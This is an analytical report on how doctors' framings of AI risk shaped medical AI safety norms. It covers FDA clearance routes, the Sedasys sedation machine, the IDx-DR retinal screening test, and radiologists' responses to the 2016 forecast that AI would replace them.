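# How Clinical Professions Have Framed AI Risk and How This Shaped Medical AI Safety Norms

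## What counts as a framing of AI risk, and who sets safety norms in medicine

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes over part of a clinician's work, such as reading a scan, flagging a patient who may be getting worse or renewing a prescription. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had 1,614 AI devices on its public list in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), up from 1,451 a year earlier. Most are for radiology, which accounted for 77% in July 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank.

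Clinicians have argued about the risks of medical AI since at least the 1980s, but they have meant different things by "risk". Some meant a risk to their own work, some a risk to patients, and a few a risk to humanity. Over the same decades, safety norms for medical AI have developed. These are the laws, standards, professional policies and established habits that govern how people test and use it. Some of these norms resulted from clinicians' arguments. But because professional bodies issue statements frequently, and regulators and companies have their own reasons to act, each claim that an argument led to a norm needs its own evidence.

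### Three frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that defines what the problem is, who is at risk and what someone should do about it. The usual definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), who described framing as picking out parts of a situation and making them "more salient", and so promoting a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy (quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). Two people can agree on every fact about a tool and still frame it differently by emphasizing different facts.

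In the job-displacement frame, the risk is to clinicians, whose work, income or authority AI will take over. *The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022) quotes an early example, a 1986 article on whether the computer could replace the doctor, which described physicians who felt "threatened by a machine that is superior to man in memorizing facts".

In the patient-safety frame, the danger is that errors will harm patients, and the remedy is testing and supervision. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), used this frame in January 2026 when discussing a Utah trial of AI prescription renewals. He told Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, that when software makes clinical decisions "without appropriate physician oversight, patients are put at risk".

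The existential-risk frame treats AI as a possible cause of human extinction or irreversible catastrophe. The best-known version is the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", which appeared in a newspaper article that Bunz and Braghieri include in their sample. The occasion was assistive software that let Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, speak twice as fast. Clinicians have used this frame much less than the other two.

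Statements often mix frames, sometimes within one sentence. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), objecting to the same Utah trial, called overseeing refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners for critical safety and clinical reasons". The board claims the task for one group and gives patients' welfare as the reason. Its sentence cannot be assigned to a single frame because the rule it supports does two things. Requiring a physician to review each refill protects patients to the extent that physicians catch bad refills, and it keeps physicians in control of refills whether or not they catch them.

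### The newspaper story that professions were answering

Clinicians chose their frames when the public was already reading about machines that beat doctors. A study by Bunz and Braghieri gives some idea of how often. They searched a newspaper database for "artificial intelligence medicine" in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Daily Telegraph* and *The Guardian* from January 1980 to October 2019. They found 365 articles, of which only eight were from the 1980s and 65% were from 2010 or later.

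The two researchers picked eleven of the 169 articles from 1980 to 2014 for close reading. They removed duplicates from the 196 later articles, leaving 171, and asked three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the AI replaces the doctor, whether it outperforms the doctor, and whether the writer addresses it as a person. They answered yes to the first for 47 articles, to the second for 49 and to the third for 42. About 38% of the articles got at least one yes (49% in *The Wall Street Journal*, 31% in the *Telegraph* and 29% in *The Guardian*), and 16% got all three. Depictions of AI replacing doctors and of AI outperforming them both peaked in 2018, two years after a much-repeated forecast that AI would replace radiologists.

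The close readings show how news coverage could overstate the research. In 1991 *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Computer 'Brain' Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Heart Attack Patients", about a test on 331 people with chest pain at a San Diego emergency room. The scientific paper reported that the network had better sensitivity than the physicians, but concluded only that it "may be a valuable aid".

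The figure of 365 is the number of search results, while the percentages are based on 171 articles from three newspapers, which Bunz and Braghieri do not present as representative. Their conclusion that the press tends to present AI as outperforming doctors is also a little stronger than their count supports, since 62% of the coded articles used none of the three framings. They studied newspaper coverage and did not examine whether doctors or nurses read the articles or replied to them. Their study does show that the story of AI replacing doctors was circulating widely before most of the professional statements of the 2020s, and that technology companies featured heavily in it. Among the ten organisations named most often in the later articles, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM accounted for 61 mentions, and public institutions for 17.

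"Replacing" and "outperforming" also call for different answers. A doctor can respond to a forecast of replacement by talking about jobs, but can answer a claim that the machine is better only by addressing the quality of care.

### Why a threatened profession talks about safety

The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave an influential account of such contests in *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott calls the link between a profession and a piece of work a jurisdiction. Professions compete for jurisdictions, as psychiatrists and social workers did over the treatment of mental illness. They compete using abstract knowledge, which lets a profession redescribe a problem as one within its own competence. Abbott's examples, quoted in Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008), include medicine taking over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children.

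But others have to recognise a profession's claim. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, summarises Abbott as saying that professions press their claims on public, legal and professional audiences, and that the settlement may be exclusive control, the subordination of one group to another, or a division of the work. The historical study *A Disputed Hegemony* applies Abbott to Dutch neurosurgery between 1930 and 1952, reading him to say that a profession wins by persuading outsiders that it does the task better than its rivals.

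If the rival is software rather than another profession, we can expect doctors who want to keep a task to argue from patient safety, whether or not the software is dangerous. They must persuade legislators and the public, who have much more reason to care about patients than about doctors' incomes.

That last point limits how much one can learn from hearing the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a medical society would object on safety grounds 95% of the time when a tool is dangerous and 80% of the time when it is safe. Hearing the objection would then multiply the odds of danger by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is a small increase. A self-interested motive makes an objection weak evidence of danger, but it does not make the objection false or turn it into evidence of safety.

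The content of the objection settles the matter, and anyone can check it. In the Utah dispute, the American College of Physicians, the society of internal medicine doctors, argued that a high rate of agreement between the AI and physician reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe across real patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) answered a different concern, about incomplete records, by pointing out that telehealth companies already refill prescriptions without a patient's earlier records. Both claims would be just as true or false if somebody with no stake in the dispute had made them.

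Abbott's account also helps explain why professionals in these disputes are uneasy about scores and redescribe the contested work. In a passage quoted in *Metrics and comparison in a generative AI-infused university* (Carrigan, 2023), Abbott wrote that results outsiders can easily measure invite evaluation from outside the profession and help competitors prove themselves superior. Whyte responded to the Utah company's accuracy figures by saying that such claims "do not replace clinical judgment". Utah's agreement with the company called the renewals "routine", but the licensing board wrote that each one requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making". Abbott's account would lead us to expect the board to describe the work this way, though the description may also be correct.

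Professions sometimes give up work willingly. Abbott thought they need to hand off "dangerously routine work" to stay expert, and Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, found this happening. They interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres about AI that outlines healthy organs on scans so that the radiation beam can spare them. This was a core task, and the staff were glad to give most of it away. One oncologist said the department could no longer do without the tool. Oncologists kept the final say over every outline, which probably helped. All five centres had used the tools for at least a year, so the study offers little evidence about places that turned them down. Radiologists in an earlier study, which Baeza and colleagues cite, saw diagnostic AI as a challenge to their jurisdiction. Even in radiology, motives look mixed. *Professionals'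 responses to the introduction of AI innovations in radiology*, a qualitative study, describes staff who were no "Luddites" and whose scepticism was partly a response to inflated claims for the technology.

### Who makes the rules, and with what force

The FDA's powers over medical devices date from a 1976 law. Makers of moderate- and high-risk devices generally need the agency's permission before selling them, and FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three ways to get it. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no counterpart on the market. If a counterpart exists, the maker can use the 510(k) route by showing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate. The FDA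 then "clears" the device rather than approving it.

The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) sets out the definition of equivalence. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or a different technology that raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness. By the count of IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, 1,553 of the 1,614 AI devices on the list came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA does review safety and performance data, but the standard it has almost always applied to "FDA-cleared" AI is equivalence to a device already on sale.

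How a device is regulated therefore depends heavily on its intended use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses*, this is the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling, which can be shown by labels, advertising, public statements or the design itself. A maker's knowledge that doctors use a device for something else is not enough on its own to change its intended use. Two programs with identical code have different intended uses if one is sold to help a radiologist find suspicious spots and the other to declare scans normal with no radiologist involved. The second would have trouble claiming the first as its predicate. Words like "assist" can therefore have legal consequences, which is a reason to take seriously what can look like a quarrel over vocabulary, such as the AMA's preference for the term "augmented intelligence".

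A December 2016 law excluded certain decision-support programs from the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition is that the professional using the program can ["independently review the basis"]() for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. A clinician's ability to check the software has therefore helped determine whether federal device rules apply for a decade. FDA guidance issued in January 2026 lets more products reach the market without prior review, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026).

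Device law governs products, while the states license people through boards that admit and discipline practitioners. State law also sets each profession's scope of practice, the clinical acts its licence permits. A board can end a doctor's career, but its power over software, which holds no licence, is much less clear. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the Utah board could only recommend that the state suspend the prescription-renewal trial, and that officials replied the next day and kept the agreement. Some lawyers also doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

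Professional societies, which represent members of a profession or specialty, have no authority over non-members. They publish policies, lobby, and supply experts to bodies that do have power. Medical journals influence researchers because they can refuse papers that omit what a reporting guideline requires. Hospitals decide which tools to buy and switch on, and some build their own. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Payers, meaning insurers and public health programmes, can keep a lawful device from being used by declining to pay for it. Liability law affects all of these groups. In most jurisdictions, as *Reconfiguring work* points out, radiologists remain legally responsible for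 the reports they validate, which restrains hospitals however capable the software is.

### Telling influence from coincidence

With so many rule-makers, and so many people petitioning them, a profession's demand will often resemble some later rule by chance. Four questions help to separate influence from resemblance:

1. Does the profession's wording reappear in the rule?
2. Did the profession's statement come before the rule?
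3. Did members of the profession help to write the rule?
4. Would something else explain the rule just as well?

An FDA discussion paper of August 2026, on devices that use generative AI, illustrates how to apply the questions. The FDA suggested a "competency assessment" for such devices, a term from medical education, and drew inspiration from how physicians are trained and evaluated. Two of the officials presenting the paper, the director of the FDA's device centre and the head of its digital health office, hold medical degrees. Judging by its wording and authorship, the paper seems clearly influenced by the medical profession.

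The answers to the other two questions complicate this picture somewhat. The FDA's announcement credits no professional society with the idea, so there is no earlier statement whose date we could check, and doctors who work for a regulator do not represent their profession. Doctors were also not the only ones who wanted clinicians in charge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked for "clinician oversight" to be central to the design of the rules, and the Chamber is a business federation whose members include device makers. Its letter was one of more than 500 comments, many of them in conflict, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA had not yet turned the paper into policy in early November, when Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) surveyed the responses. If that policy requires clinician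 oversight, it will contain language that both the medical societies and the business lobby have used.

Dates can rule out a claim of influence. A society that asked in 2020 for software whose reasoning doctors can review was asking for something Congress had written into law in 2016, so its request cannot have produced that clause. Shared wording is stronger evidence the more distinctive it is. "Patient safety" appears in everyone's letters and shows almost nothing, while an odd phrase or unusual numerical threshold that appears in a society's statement and later in a regulation is hard to explain except by copying. Authorship is stronger evidence when the drafters served as a society's nominees than when they merely held the same degree as its members.

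## A sedation machine and an eye test that act without a specialist

Sedasys, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, gave patients the sedative propofol during examinations of the gut without an anesthesiologist administering it. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without an eye doctor reading them. Each let a less specialised team do work that specialists had regarded as theirs. Anesthesiologists lobbied against Sedasys for years, and its maker abandoned it in March 2016, 17 months after launch. IDx-DR, by contrast, received a billing code and was included in diabetes guidelines.

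Sedasys followed fixed dosing rules, so many people would not call it AI today. This report includes it because the FDA had to decide how far a machine could replace a specialist, and the specialists had a lot to lose.

### An old quarrel over propofol

The dispute began with propofol, a sedative that acts and wears off quickly but stops a patient's breathing if too much is given. Its American label therefore restricts its use to people trained in general anesthesia who are not also carrying out the procedure. A gastroenterologist who wanted propofol for a colonoscopy had to bring in an anesthesiologist or a nurse anesthetist. The alternative was an older sedative such as midazolam, which a nurse could give under the gastroenterologist's direction but left patients hazy for much of the day.

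In 2005 the American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the FDA to remove that restriction from the label. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) testified against the petition, and the FDA rejected it in August 2010. According to the society's own account, *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010), the agency noted that the warning matched the society's recommendations and judged the risks serious enough to justify the added cost of an anesthesiologist.

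The Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015) put anesthesia fees for a colonoscopy at up to $2,000, compared with $150 to $200 for Sedasys, and cited an estimate that $1.1 billion was spent on anesthesia for colonoscopies in 2009. So patient safety and anesthesiologists' income were both arguments for the same rule before the FDA decided on the machine.

### How Sedasys worked

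FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how Sedasys worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure throughout. A recorded voice and a vibrating handset periodically prompted the patient to squeeze it, and the machine limited further dose increases according to the response.

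If blood oxygen fell to 92%, Sedasys paused the drug and resumed at a lower rate once the reading recovered. If the patient stopped breathing, or oxygen fell further, the machine stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. It also raised the oxygen supply automatically. Only a person could increase the sedation, either by raising the rate (at most once every three minutes) or by pressing a button for a small extra dose (at most once every 90 seconds). The FDA called this arrangement "semi-autonomous" control.

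The main trial, run at eight US centres in 2007, randomised 1,000 patients having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. One group got propofol through Sedasys and the other got the usual midazolam-type drugs with an opioid. In both groups a nurse gave the sedation under a gastroenterologist's direction, and neither clinician had training in general anesthesia. The main measure was a score that combined how often, how long and how far a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%.

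| Result | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean oxygen-shortfall score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Patients whose oxygen fell too low, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Mean recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Sedation deeper than intended, all patients | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |

On the main measure, Sedasys was clearly safer than usual care for colonoscopies. It also scored better for upper-gut examinations, but chance could easily explain that difference. The result in the last row of the table caused the trouble.

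### Refusal and approval

In May 2009 the FDA's advisory panel on anesthesia devices voted 8–2 to approve Sedasys with conditions. At that meeting the ASA raised concerns including a lack of safety data and limits on how the device measured oxygen, according to Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. Anesthesiologists also argued that no machine could replicate their skills or cope with an emergency, the Americus Times-Recorder reported.

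The FDA's device centre went against its panel, declaring the device not approvable in February 2010 and formally denying approval that October. The company appealed, and FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), the notice of the appeal hearing, sets out both sides. Five Sedasys patients had slipped briefly into general anesthesia, against one in the comparison group. The centre called the excess deep sedation a "serious safety signal". The company replied that none of the five had stopped breathing or run short of oxygen.

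The centre's numbers are weak evidence of a difference between the two methods. If both were equally likely to sedate people too deeply, a gap as large as 12 against 5 would still appear in nearly one trial in ten. But the centre was also worried about the staff who would be present. Gastroenterology teams do not normally learn to manage a patient under general anesthesia, and the company had not run a study to show that its training course would prepare them.

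The two sides also disagreed about the comparison group. The centre wanted Sedasys tested against propofol given by someone trained in anesthesia. Without that comparison, it wrote in its denial letter, "we cannot evaluate the distinct risks" of using the machine (quoted in The Hospitalist's *FDA Review of Propofol Administration Device in Limbo*). The company thought Sedasys should be compared with midazolam, the treatment it would replace.

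Each was right about a different group of patients. For patients who would otherwise get midazolam from a nurse, the trial made the right comparison, and Sedasys did well. For patients who would otherwise have an anesthesiologist, it didn't make the relevant comparison. Which group mattered more, and therefore how the trial should have been designed, depended on whether the machine would mostly replace midazolam or take over anesthesiologists' jobs.

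The hearing was due in December 2011, but the company withdrew its appeal after the FDA agreed to look at the application again, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*. Approval followed in May 2013, with tight restrictions:

- The patients had to be healthy adults having one of the two procedures, under no more than moderate sedation.
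- One trained team member had to watch the patient and manage the sedation, and take no part in the procedure.
- An anesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available, and the FDA expected the company to write this into its contracts with hospitals.

To get the last restriction lifted, the company had to run two more studies. In one, with 866 patients, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would keep the restriction in place. In the other, with 7,430 patients, two rescues by an anesthesia professional would also keep it in place.

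Once approval looked likely, the anesthesiologists' society dropped its outright opposition and pushed for restrictive guidelines instead, the Americus Times-Recorder reported. After the approval, it set up a committee to review the FDA's restrictions and planned talks with the company about supervision and training, according to Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*. In 2014 it issued guidelines for using the device but did not endorse it, HealthLeaders noted. The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists, whose members are also paid to give propofol, responded to the approval that hands-on care from its members or from anesthesiologists was still the safest option.

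Anesthesiologists were divided over Sedasys, though. An anesthesiologist, Randy Hickle, came up with the idea, and the company launched the device at the ASA's annual meeting, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Sedasys launches computer-assisted personalized sedation system* (2014). An international society of anesthesia pharmacologists developed the training course that helped it win approval.

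### Why Sedasys failed

Seven months after the launch, four American hospitals were using Sedasys. Johnson & Johnson had intended a slow rollout, but it never got much further. Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* quotes the company's March 2016 statement that it was leaving the business to concentrate on "high growth" opportunities. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions a wider restructuring, poor sales and "tremendous pushback from anesthesiologists". A restructuring can explain the timing of the exit, but companies do not usually drop products that are selling well, which leaves the question of why hospitals did not want Sedasys.

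Mahmoud and Mason (2018), two anesthesiologists, blamed the product in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* for three reasons: the machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for busy upper-gut clinics, and moderate sedation satisfied neither patients nor doctors. In the trial, doctors rated their satisfaction with Sedasys at 92 out of 100 for colonoscopies, against 76 for usual sedation, which seems to conflict with the third reason, but they were comparing it with midazolam. By 2014 many gastroenterologists could compare it with an anesthesiologist giving propofol at whatever depth the procedure needed. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, had warned before the launch that successful procedures often need deep sedation and that the device might even raise costs.

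The staffing condition made the cost problem worse. Sedasys was attractive because it could save an anesthesia fee, and it would have saved the most in clinics with no anesthesia staff, which the FDA's restriction ruled out. A hospital that qualified already had an anesthesia professional on the premises and was paying for that person's time, directly or indirectly. It could still gain from faster recovery, though that was a much less attractive benefit than doing without an anesthesiologist. The hospital in Toledo, Ohio, that the Americus Times-Recorder visited hoped to fit in two or three more colonoscopies a day in each suite.

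The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, gave more weight to the profession. Its *Case study* gives the root cause as "no market demand" and lists the ASA's opposition first under that heading, along with the small number of procedures the device could serve. The Toledo administrator who brought in Sedasys had to overcome objections from staff, which is some direct evidence of resistance inside hospitals. The company also began a recall in May 2015, in the FDA's most serious class, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. Mahmoud and Mason do not list the recall among their reasons.

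The restrictions and the product's limits look like the best explanation for the weak sales. They would have hurt sales even if every anesthesiologist had welcomed the machine, whereas a professional society's disapproval alone does not stop a hospital from buying something that saves it money. Professional resistance probably mattered most where it helped shape the restrictions. Evidence from hospitals that considered Sedasys and turned it down could show whether this is right.

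### A retinal test in the primary care office

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before a patient notices anything wrong, and early treatment can save sight. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends yearly eye examinations for people with type 2 diabetes, but many never reach an eye doctor. IDx-DR moves the first check to the primary care clinics these patients already visit. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks that the images are good enough, then recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. The test is fully autonomous because no doctor reviews the images before it gives a result.

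The FDA authorised the eye test in April 2018 through the De Novo route, for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The evidence came from a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues, 2018). Staff with no experience of eye imaging ran the test after a short training session. Specialist graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin judged who had the disease from wider, stereoscopic photographs and retinal scans, so the trial compared the software's results with diagnoses based on better images than the software had received.

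Before the trial began, the researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the test catches, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Among the 819 people with usable results, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Specificity was comfortably above its target, but the margin of error for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below its target. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company that funded the trial and sells the test, but setting the targets in advance and using outside graders left less room for that interest to affect the result.

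Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have disease serious enough to refer. With such figures, the test would catch about 87 of them, miss 13, and refer about 84 people who did not need it. Roughly 171 people would go on to an eye specialist, about half of them unnecessarily, and 829 would go home until the next year.

The American Diabetes Association's guidelines at first described FDA-authorised AI as an alternative to traditional screening whose benefits and best use were still unclear. By 2025, its *Standards of Care in Diabetes* listed these systems as an appropriate way to screen, provided that patients who test positive can get a timely eye examination. This condition matters because IDx-DR screens for only one disease, while a full examination can also find glaucoma or cataracts.

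Paying for the eye test required a separate decision. American doctors bill with codes that the American Medical Association maintains, and a code for automated retinal analysis at the point of care took effect in January 2021. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, set a national price for it the following year. A primary care office could then charge for the test as it would for a blood test.

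The company also accepted legal responsibility for the test's performance and carried malpractice insurance, which makers of diagnostic software rarely did. Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) defended this in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, arguing that a family doctor cannot read a retinal photograph well enough to catch the software's mistakes and so should not be held liable for them. The doctor remains responsible for acting on the result, for example by making the referral.

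This arrangement removes a good reason for a doctor to refuse the test, and it gives the company a financial motive to keep errors down. It protects patients less than it may seem to, because a patient the test wrongly clears may not learn of the mistake until their sight deteriorates, and would then have to show that the missed result caused the harm.

IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker is now called Digital Diagnostics. Acceptance has not led quickly to widespread use. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 claims under the retinal code up to mid-2023, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. Competing products use the same code, so IDx-DR accounted for only some of those claims.

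### Explaining the different receptions

The most obvious difference is whether specialists were already doing the work. Anesthesiologists were present at a growing share of colonoscopies when Sedasys arrived, while much of the retinal screening that guidelines called for was not being done. It is easier for specialists to give up work they are not already doing. But the Toledo gastroenterologist usually gave the sedation himself because his hospital was short of anesthesiologists, so in some places Sedasys too would have done work that specialists were not doing.

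Money also seems to fit as an explanation, since Sedasys threatened a fee of up to $2,000 while a retinal test sends patients to eye specialists. In the example above, specialists see 171 of every 1,000 people tested, so they gain visits only if fewer than 171 of those people would have gone for an eye examination anyway, which happens only where screening rates are very low. Elsewhere they lose visits, but these are mostly routine checks of healthy eyes, and the patients they gain are more likely to need treatment. Anesthesiologists had no similar compensation, because patients whom Sedasys handled well did not need an anesthesiologist.

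The FDA permitted Sedasys only for healthy adults having one of two procedures, and IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Both limits were strict, so they explain very little about why the two devices were treated differently. The consequences of a mistake differed more. An oversedated patient can stop breathing and die within minutes, so somebody has to be there to help, whereas a patient with missed retinopathy usually has another chance at the next yearly test. Even regulators and doctors with no financial stake would have had reason to treat Sedasys more warily.

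The two devices also differed in liability, though how much this mattered is hard to tell. The Sedasys approval relied on a trained team at the bedside and an anesthesia professional within reach to deal with the machine's failures. That professional might have to rescue a patient whose sedation someone else had managed, which would worry anyone concerned about being sued. With IDx-DR, the company accepted liability for the result. But it could do so partly because the device's errors caused harm more slowly and were less often catastrophic, so the difference in liability may be more a consequence of the difference in danger than a separate cause.

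IDx-DR's slow uptake is another reason to doubt that professional hostility alone explains what happened to Sedasys. The retinal test had a guideline, a billing code and an insured maker, but most clinics did not use it in its first years. New medical devices often sell poorly for ordinary reasons such as equipment costs, staff time and disruption to the working day.

### How far the professions shaped the rules

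The FDA used the ASA's sedation scale to define how deeply Sedasys could sedate patients, and the ASA's classes of physical health to define which patients it could sedate. By the wording test, these distinctive terms plainly came from the profession. But they were also in general use across medicine, so they are evidence that anesthesiologists had supplied the concepts, and only weak evidence that their lobbying had worked. The timing is consistent with influence, since the ASA objected in 2009 and the FDA refused approval in 2010.

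Other evidence suggests that the society was not responsible for the FDA's decision. The FDA's own advisers on anesthesia devices backed approval, and the agency overruled them. The oversedation data and the propofol label could also have led cautious officials to reject the machine without the society's influence.

If the ASA did influence the outcome, it most likely did so by helping to defend the restriction on propofol's label. In August 2010 the FDA defended that restriction and noted that the society's recommendations agreed with it. Two months later the FDA's device centre denied approval to Sedasys, largely because the company had not shown that people excluded by the restriction could use propofol safely.

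Professional influence is easier to establish with IDx-DR. An ophthalmologist created the product, and its cut-off for referral comes from a severity scale that eye researchers had developed decades earlier. The billing code is an even clearer case, because a doctors' organisation maintains the code set and wrote that rule. The diabetes guideline cannot have caused the FDA's decision, because it came later. On developer liability, the company may have influenced the profession rather than the reverse, since it was already accepting responsibility when the American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that makers of autonomous AI should do so.

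## Radiology and the 2016 forecast that it would be replaced

Sedasys and IDx-DR each took over one task, but in 2016 radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, heard that AI would soon take over their whole specialty. The best-known warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton now calls the forecast a bad one, though he still expects AI to read nearly all scans.

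### What Hinton said

Hinton made the forecast at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. *Is the Singularity Near?*, an essay by a mostly retired radiologist, gives the fullest version of his remarks. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, would outperform radiologists within five years because it would learn from far more scans than any person could. He added that it might take ten years, and that there were plenty of radiologists already.

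The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the prediction in this statement from the prescription. Hinton predicted that AI would do the diagnostic part of radiology without human help, which was within his expertise. His prescription, to stop training radiologists, also assumed that reading images was nearly the whole job, that cheaper reading would not lead doctors to order many more scans, and that hospitals, regulators and courts would accept reports no doctor had checked.

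American doctors train in radiology for about five years after medical school, so someone who started in 2016 would have qualified at about the time Hinton expected machines to outperform radiologists. Training too many radiologists is a much less serious mistake than training too few. If training had stopped and the machines had taken ten years, or needed supervision, patients would have depended on a shrinking group of radiologists, and a restarted training programme would have needed another five years to produce anyone.

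The forecasts became bolder as people retold them. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes Hinton as having predicted that AI would do everything radiologists do within five years, which omits his mention of "ten years" and considerably broadens the rest of his claim. In November 2016, *The New Yorker* reported President Obama's view that radiologists were already losing their jobs to AI. An American College of Radiology leader replied in HealthManagement's *Do AI and machine learning herald the end of radiology?* (2018) that, as far as they knew, this had not happened.

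### Doctors who expected radiology to end or merge

Doctors made some of the forecasts, including one that appeared before Hinton's talk. In September 2016 Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists". According to AuntMinnie's *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?*, they expected digitised images to go straight to algorithms, and thought patient-safety advocates would come to recommend algorithms over humans. Clinicians could argue from patient safety, but so could supporters of algorithms if the algorithms read images more accurately.

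Emanuel, an oncologist who helped design the Affordable Care Act, took the message to the American College of Radiology's annual meeting. In an article for the college's journal, written with Katie Chockley, he called machine learning the "most potent threat" to the specialty. Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* replied that Emanuel had "expertise in neither machine learning nor radiology". That was true of Emanuel but not of Hinton or Andrew Ng, the founder of Google's deep learning project, who had made a similar forecast in *The Economist* that June.

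In *JAMA* on 29 November 2016, the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed that radiology respond to the threat of replacement by merging with pathology into one specialty of "information specialists". These specialists would manage what AI extracted from images and tissue samples and advise other doctors on what it meant. HealthManagement's *Radiologists and Pathologists as Information Specialists* quotes the proposal as saying that radiologists "must allow themselves to be displaced by computers" in simple tasks such as screening CT scans for lung cancer. Jha and Topol cited the volume of work, since a CT scan of a badly injured patient can contain 4,000 images. AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?* adds that one such specialist might handle screening for an entire African town.

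Abbott would similarly advise a threatened profession to hand off routine work and keep authority over it. But this is a large concession, because if one specialist can screen a town, fewer specialists are needed per scan. Jha and Topol's assurance that both specialties would thrive therefore depended on demand growing to match. The two specialties have not merged.

### The answer radiologists settled on

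By 2017 radiologists had begun to converge on a milder reply, that AI would augment them. Two of them, Recht and Bryan, named FDA approval for programs that diagnose autonomously, patients' acceptance, and lawsuits against software makers as obstacles to a full takeover, according to Health Imaging's *AI will augment rather than replace radiologists*. These obstacles all concern whether people would let the machines work alone, not how well the machines read images. In *The Bright, Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Future of Neuroimaging Reading*, Hainc, Federau and colleagues (2017) argued that AI would take over tedious detection work because radiologists had an estimated three seconds per image and a doctor shortage was coming. But a shortage of doctors is also a reason to let machines work unaided, and Hainc and colleagues acknowledged that a superhuman AI might look like a logical replacement.

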